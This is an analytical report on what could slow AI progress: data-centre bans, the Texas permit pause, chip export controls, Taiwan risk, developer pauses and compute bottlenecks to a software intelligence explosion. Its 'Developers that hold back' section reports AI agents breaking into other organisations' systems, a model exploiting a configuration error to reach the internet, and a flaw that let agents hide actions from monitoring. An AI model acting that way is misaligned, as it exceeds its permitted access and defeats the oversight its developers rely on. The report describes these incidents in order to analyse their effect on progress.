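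Many of the restrictions apply only to large sites. The most common limit was 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That is slightly less than the 27 megawatts Epoch AI estimated for the training of Llama 3.1 405B, and about a fortieth of what the largest sites of 2026 can draw. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts while their largest projects face delays, so some of these sites would fall under the limit. Small sites are better suited to answering users' questions than to training a large model, which needs very fast links between many chips.

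The votes will probably stop few projects that are already under way, because state law often protects developers that got approval before the rules changed, as National Law Review points out. Developers can also look for sites under the tens of thousands of other local governments in the United States. Companies with approved sites may benefit, because fewer new sites will compete with theirs.

### How many projects opposition stops

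Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, has produced the most widely quoted counts. It estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects over about two years to March 2025. The total for 2025 was roughly $156 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

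These sums overstate how much construction the industry has lost. Data Center Watch searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It counts a project as blocked if authorities refuse permission or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and as delayed if the developer is still seeking approval on a disrupted timetable. A project still counts as blocked if the developer withdraws it and then proposes something similar nearby.

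The largest blocked project in the first report was of this kind. Tract, a developer, withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 after residents objected. In August it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. The withdrawn plan accounted for nearly four fifths of the $18 billion in projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked. The other $46 billion in projects was only delayed, and more than half of that was a single development in Virginia that opponents were fighting in court. Data Center Watch also warns that power supply, regulation and the market contribute to many delays.

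Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a much smaller figure for the capacity held up, 2.3 gigawatts (GW). By comparison, 38 GW is expected to open in 2027. The 2.3 GW figure covers only formal bans, not lawsuits, refused rezonings or withdrawals. Many bans also apply where nobody has yet proposed to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments adopting restrictions before developers submit plans.

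Both counts are compatible with opposition mostly moving data centres elsewhere. Moving will get harder if restrictions spread, because a suitable site also needs land, water and a strong power connection. A ban matters more in a county with a large substation than in one where nobody could have built a data centre anyway.

### The pause in Texas

Statewide restrictions are harder to avoid. According to BGR's *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?*, fifteen states had tried to pause data center construction by August 2026, but only New York's moratorium, on sites above 20 megawatts, had passed and survived. Texas is a more important case because it has 88 gigawatts of planned capacity, nearly a quarter of the national total, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

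On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to Texas's main grid. In a letter quoted in POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), he wrote that the queue was more than five times the grid's record demand, which was 91 GW, set in July. The grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first joint study of large users and stopped letting new data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

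According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the August order likely exempts sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso, and sites that generate all their own electricity without connecting to the grid. The September order made the second exemption much less useful because gas turbines need air-pollution permits. The regulator still cleared some construction permits until it shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

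Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Ten days later his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by 16 November permit processing had resumed. SpaceX soon received a permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November, ERCOT had not publicly ended its own pause. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had answered the audit by 3 December, but only six of more than 400 had said they would let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT must finish the audit by 10 December, and state regulators will discuss it a week later.

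Hinojosa plans to impose a new pause on 19 January, to last until the legislature passes new protections. If the pause continues until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad Energy expects it to delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the 121 GW it expects the whole country to add from 2027 to 2030. If the pauses lasted another year, American capacity at the end of 2029 would be 170 GW instead of 177 GW. The effect is small because builders have already started on about half of the capacity planned for 2027–28. Slow construction delays much more capacity, nearly a third of what Rystad Energy expects in those two years.

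Rystad Energy's estimate mainly concerns permits and depends on developers filing for some of them early. A grid pause that lasted well into 2027 could delay more projects, because it also affects finished buildings. Cleanview finds that governors or governors-elect have imposed or promised a pause in nine states, which have 41% of the planned national capacity. Most candidates described temporary measures to allow time for new rules. If several large states extended them for years, developers would have fewer good places to build, and the pauses could start to slow the growth of American compute.

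### Help from Washington

President Donald Trump wants to speed up construction. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to shorten their reviews of large data centres, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants. According to Tom's Hardware, he has also persuaded technology companies, governors and utilities to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", a promise that data centres will cover their own costs.

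Federal help works best on federal land and for projects that need federal permits, and does much less for a developer that needs a county to rezone a field. The federal government could go further in an emergency. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets a president put orders needed for national defence ahead of other customers' orders. Using it for transformers or turbines would help AI companies at once, but total supply would grow only as manufacturers expanded.

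Laws on the most advanced AI models have so far had little direct effect on the speed of AI progress. The main ones in California and the European Union require developers to assess risks, publish information about their safety measures and report serious incidents. These laws create extra work for developers but don't limit how much compute they may use.

### Export controls and the Chinese test case

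To limit China's access to compute, the United States began requiring licences in October 2022 to sell it the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has tightened and loosened the terms several times since. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV lithography machines to China, so Chinese factories have to print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips.

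Chinese laboratories apparently haven't fallen far behind, although they should have if progress depends heavily on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months, and Chinese laboratories make most of the strongest open models.

The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give a rough idea of how large a handicap that is. Counting better algorithms as well as more chips, the largest runs have gained a factor of about fifteen a year in effective compute. Over four months, the gain is:

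15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

A four-month lag therefore corresponds to having about 40% of the leader's effective compute. On the same assumptions, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would be about ten months behind. Either the best Chinese laboratories have more compute than one would expect under the controls, or they make up for the shortage in other ways.

Chinese companies have several ways to get advanced chips despite US export controls. Some bought chips before the rules changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the original controls, and could sell it to China until late 2023. A stockpile quickly loses importance. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed stock that starts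 at 10% of the total falls to 1.6% after two years. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some into China. Outsiders don't know exactly how much compute these routes add.

Chinese developers can also learn from the leaders. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets them skip some of the experiments that the stronger model required. Published research also helps, because a laboratory that keeps up with new methods needs less compute to match last year's best model. Both would help less if the leaders ran short of chips, because there would be less progress to copy.

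The size of the gap is uncertain too. Open models may do better on public tests than in everyday use, and American companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Either would make the gap look smaller than it is. Open models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, since Chinese companies may keep their best models closed.

The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that a determined follower can stay close with restricted chips, but weak evidence about the effects of a worldwide shortage. The controls may also take time to work. If American developers' training compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese developers' only 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would double each year, adding about three months to China's lag each time. An increase in the lag from four months to ten by 2028 would suggest that this was happening. So far, the controls have probably redirected more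 compute than they have eliminated, because chips are scarce and other customers will usually buy those that Nvidia can't sell to China.

### Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most of the AI chip supply, since TSMC makes about 90% of these chips, mostly on the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could shut down the plants without damaging them. It would also keep out the high-bandwidth memory shipped from South Korea for packaging. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but they are of little use without packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

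If the recent trend continued, companies would add about 63 million H100 equivalents in 2027. If TSMC's share of production stopped on 1 January, they would add only about 6 million, and the world's total would reach 46 million instead of 103 million. Finished chips in warehouses would partly offset the loss for a few months. After that, recovery would depend on new plants elsewhere, which take at least two to three years to build and need machines from the same few suppliers.

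As in a financial crash, companies would keep the chips they already installed, unless the war reached their data centres or governments took over some of the capacity for military use. Growth in compute would still nearly stop. None of the other political risks could slow the whole industry so sharply, but this one is little help in predicting the pace of AI in a year when shipping continues. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave wars of all kinds a 30% chance of derailing AGI by 2043.

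### Developers that hold back

AI companies can stop their own work much faster than a state can change its rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached the systems of three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

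OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the interruption at 11 days.

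Even if both of OpenAI's pauses had stopped all its progress, they would have delayed it by 25 days, or 7% of a year. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the August pause covered only one kind of training and researchers could work on other things. Anthropic's pause had no obvious lasting effect on its speed, since METR estimated that by October its progress was about twice as fast as before. These pauses were the clearest cases in 2026 of decisions that directly stopped work on frontier models, and they delayed that work by weeks.

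The security changes may last longer. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times. Training without internet access may also slow some research, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

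In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the speed of progress among companies and seeking cooperation between governments. Altman agreed publicly and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Admitting evaluators is easier than slowing down, because a company can do it without giving up its lead.

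Both companies have kept expanding since then, and each raised billions of dollars in November. Their commitments make a long pause expensive. Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest compute contracts, so it would have to pay for chips it could use only for other work. Meanwhile, rivals that kept training would catch up. An agreement binding all the leading developers would protect Anthropic from those rivals, but it would still have to pay for the chips.

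## Can more research effort make up for scarce compute?

Shortages of chips, electricity, money and permission slow AI by limiting compute. If a large workforce of AI researchers could make up for missing compute with more or better thinking, AI might keep improving despite the shortages. Otherwise, limits on hardware also limit software progress.

### Ideas have to be tested

Machine-learning researchers can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will improve a model, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. A million AI researchers would think of far more changes than any company has chips to test. They could waste less compute by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing more informative experiments. But once they had removed that waste, the number of chips would still limit how many changes they could test.

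In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson clearly sets out the objection that limited compute would prevent such an explosion, though he doubts it. He adds that fully optimised research on a fixed stock of chips would slow down because good ideas get harder to find.

Judgement can replace some experiments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which many researchers expected coming up with research ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. An AI system that could do this without running experiments would save compute. If it only produced more ideas, testing them would take more compute.

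### The formula and its caps

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For AI research it is:

speed of software progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Both are multiples of today's amounts, so today's speed is 1. The weight α says how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ says how well one can replace the other. Davidson sets α to 0.5. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves:

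maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ)

If ρ = −0.4, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today (0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7), however many AI researchers a company ran.

Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit. The table gives the speed of progress for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

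| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No cap |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that if AI research were similar, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson has heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply caps of roughly 2 to 100.

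### Davidson's replies

Davidson's simplest reply is that factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

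These are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but they don't show that the true ρ is closer to zero. Davidson also points out that long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. He thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. They might, but they would still have to find out which new methods work, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

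A more important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research effort and the number of experiments then both grow as software improves, so a fixed supply of chips no longer implies the cap.

Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't let developers run more of these if they use the savings to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew much faster than total compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is evidence against a tight bottleneck, but it isn't decisive, because rapid growth in the number of AI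 researchers over the same years may have made up for scarce experiments.

Small experiments may also be enough. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by extrapolating from runs that used less than a thousandth as much compute. It is less clear that small runs can show which new designs will work at large scale. Davidson adds that AI systems need only one route to progress that uses little compute, such as better training data or better software around a finished model.

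He also considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited cognitive labour. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could defend a low cap. He says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, the two values already give speeds that differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour, although even the lower speed is ten times today's.

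Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, in less than a year and without new hardware. Effective training compute has recently grown about fifteenfold a year, and at that rate the same rise would take a little over four years. At the threefold annual growth of algorithmic efficiency alone, it would take more than ten. His earlier paper with Daniel Eth assumed ρ = 0, which he thinks was probably a bit too generous.

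### How much weight compute deserves

The assumption of equal weights also matters. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, compute's weight equals its share of research spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that this share is about two thirds. The maximum speed is then (2/3)^(1/ρ), which falls from 6 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

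Even at ρ = 0, the lack of a cap does not guarantee an explosion. The formula then becomes K^α × L^(1−α). If only labour grows, the returns to software research, r, shrink to r × (1 − α). According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If compute's weight, α, is two thirds, these estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the 1 needed for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter to allow for fixed compute. Reducing it by two thirds instead would have lowered their median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

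Spending shares may overstate the importance of compute, though. A company can order more chips, but it can't easily hire more people as good as its best researchers, so extra labour of that quality may be worth more than the payroll suggests. If experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, the reduction is too large. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on these two points.

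### What four laboratories' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on companies responding to prices:

ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

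Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company doubles its compute per employee and splits its budget between compute and wages as before. If σ is above 1, it more than doubles its compute per employee, because compute can do some of the work of people. If σ is below 1, compute per employee less than doubles.

Whitfill and Wu estimated this equation in two versions, allowing for permanent differences between the companies.

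| What counts as an input | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour readily replaces compute |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour can't replace experiments |

The estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

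The results differ because the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of comparable size cost more each year, even relative to wages. When calculations became cheaper, the companies shifted spending towards compute, as one would expect if compute and researchers were good substitutes. But they also kept paying for the large experiments as those became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

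In Whitfill and Wu's model, fixed compute does not prevent an explosion if σ is above 1, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make later ones easier on balance. Under that condition, human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the versions. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the second estimate because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and we can learn little about how companies would replace an input from data in which it never changes. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, some wages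 come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork. The method treats all researchers as equally good, so it can't show whether much smarter ones would need fewer experiments.

Some statistical evidence counts against the figure of 2.58. If total research compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but it changes it completely. This is a reason to doubt the optimistic result, though it doesn't show that the pessimistic one is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

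### Improvements that work best at large scale

Scarce compute could also limit software progress if better algorithms help mainly when developers train larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training older and newer designs at many sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

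Other changes, including the choice of optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), helped about equally at every size. But most of the gain came from changes whose value depends on scale. According to Tadepalli's summary, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and the scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700. The rest is a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year.

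A freeze on compute would not cut progress to 9% a year, because a laboratory whose compute stopped growing would still work at today's very large scale, where inventions such as transformers are useful. It would lose the extra benefit of existing ideas becoming more useful as scale increases. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by the same researchers that algorithms for initial training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

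Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how scarce compute could limit the gains from better algorithms. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further does nothing. AI researchers could then keep finding better algorithms that no existing data centre was large enough to exploit.

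They also give a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have larger models. If compute stayed scarce, researchers would have reason to look for ideas that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. We can't tell how many such ideas exist from a period when compute was growing rapidly.

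The LSTM comparison also gives some support to small experiments. The transformer was already well ahead at the modest level of accuracy, so a small test would have picked the right design, though it would have greatly understated the advantage. But small experiments would miss an idea that helps only above a certain size.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Researchers can avoid some of these questions by asking how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up the next. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. From the relationship between training compute and scores, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If a one-point improvement in AI raises research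 effort by 15%, efficiency eventually rises by about 15%, and the index gains:

15 × 0.065 ≈ 1 point

That point brings another, and the acceleration sustains itself. Below 15%, each gain is smaller than the one before and the process dies out.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Each point would then lead to roughly 0.6 of another point, then 0.35, and so on, which would more than double the original gain without starting an explosion.

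The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and faster engineering doesn't speed up the rest of research by the same amount. But the trend within the period was upward, and the latest models may do more per point, so they think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

One test suggests that AI labour has limits of its own. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' costs included chips for running experiments as well as for running the agents themselves, so they apparently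 lacked good ideas rather than compute. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. The distinction matters because no number of first-year students could match one outstanding researcher. If only efficiency improves, human researchers remain a bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly.

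He estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Using data on how long 96 tasks take people, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. He estimates efficiency mainly from how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed test score has fallen.

| | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
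|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. His firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

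The main omission from Tadepalli's model is experimental compute. The model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop them. Tadepalli's efficiency figure divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, on a logarithmic scale, by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives about 1.07. If experimental compute also counts as a research input, he puts input growth at about 1.15, and the result falls to 0.8. The model also leaves out the complete automation of research, and it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency. Either could make an explosion more likely than the model suggests.

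### The laboratories' own measurements

By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at many companies, but their coding figures are poor measures of research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several from Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

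None of this showed that AI itself was improving faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic still said in August that it did not believe its models were speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Several things could explain why progress may not have sped up as much as code output. Coding is only part of research, AI-written code may be longer without being more useful, and new methods take months to reach a finished model. Compute for experiments may also have been the limit all along.

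METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though according to Rodriguez, it thought the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The case for acceleration became much stronger once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

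METR also concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it had lasted. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining difficulty, which is that a gain in efficiency can come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, and the measured gain alone isn't enough to tell which.

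METR saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. This is the most direct evidence so far against an imminent compute bottleneck, and it comes from people who saw internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, and the conclusion is weak evidence about a laboratory whose supply of chips has stopped growing. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

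The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model were no more than about five points better, since 1.15⁵ is about 2. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and personal productivity isn't the same as research effort.

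Even taken at face value, the figures can't identify ρ. On Lifland and colleagues' calculation, AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If all of that gain came from software, and software normally accounts for half of progress, software research must have gone about 2.4 times as fast. Very different assumptions in the CES formula produce nearly the same number:

| Increase in research labour | Weight of compute | ρ | Predicted speed | Cap |
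|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times, as employees reported | 1/2 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 12 times | 2/3 | 0 | 2.3 | None |
| 6 times, if they overstated it twofold | 1/2 | 0 | 2.4 | None |

The comparison is crude because the employees were describing the newest model, while the acceleration is an average over a year. But it shows that a doubling of progress is consistent with either a cap that the company would soon approach or no cap at all.

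### An experiment on labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to see how much the teams with less compute discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data. If most of it comes from better data, more AI researchers would help only to the extent that they could produce better data.

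Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and experimental compute at random. They say this would be expensive with human researchers and suggest using AI systems instead. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be useful, but few managers have seen one input change that much without the other.

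The most informative version would use AI labour and vary it widely. One group of teams would get the usual amount of both inputs, a second would get 100 times the AI labour, a third would get ten times the compute, and a fourth would get both increases. The increase in labour has to be large because, in the first table, ten times the labour gives speeds between 2.4 and 3.2 for any ρ from −0.4 to 0, a difference that chance could easily hide. At 100 times the labour, the speeds range from 3.9 to 10. The teams with extra compute would show how much weight to give compute, which can't be determined from the labour results alone.

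Each team would try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and the organisers would then test the best ideas in much larger runs. An AI laboratory or a well-funded institute could run the first stage with small models. Only a company that can pay for a frontier-scale run could check whether the best ideas still work at that size.

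## Could advanced AI remove the physical limits itself?

People design, build and run the chip plants and power stations whose scarcity now limits AI. Some researchers therefore argue that the limits will hold only until AI can do that work. AI could then design better chips, manage factories and building sites, and eventually direct robots that build more factories and robots.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

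Forethought distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. Better software takes effect on every existing chip at once. Better chip technology takes effect only as factories make new chips. Expanding chip production requires building more factories, and the machines and power supplies they need. Forethought calls a runaway process that uses all three a full-stack intelligence explosion.

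Suppose the world starts 2027 with the equivalent of 40 million H100s and would normally add 63 million that year. If new designs made each added chip twice as powerful, the year would end with 166 million instead of 103 million, a gain of about 60%. Doubling software efficiency would double the value of all 103 million.

However, research has historically yielded more for hardware than for software. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's account of its economic model of automation, cites an estimate by Davidson based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Each doubling of cumulative research effort brought about 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with about 1.25 for software. A feedback loop can accelerate if this value is above 1, so the hardware loop looks much less likely than the software loop to fall short.

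But even with high returns, each round takes time. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge plant before packaging and testing. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. In GATE's default settings, spending ten times as much on hardware research makes hardware improve only 1.4 times as fast (10^0.14).

### The industrial explosion

If AI and robots could replace human workers throughout industry, the economy could produce its own workforce and grow much faster than it ever has. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He applies a method John von Neumann developed to find the fastest rate at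 which an economy can grow when it reinvests what it makes.

Suppose 100 machines, including the robots that tend them, make 80 more machines a year while 10 wear out. The number of machines then grows 70% a year and doubles in about a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of output and there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

| Binder's case | Doubling time |
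|---|---|
| Fully automated economy with 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at present costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Whole economy, starting from today's | Several years for the first doubling |
| Electricity, starting from today's | About 4 years, then 2 |

The calculation assumes no new technology, and Binder thinks better production methods would make growth faster. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so higher mineral prices would slow growth very little.

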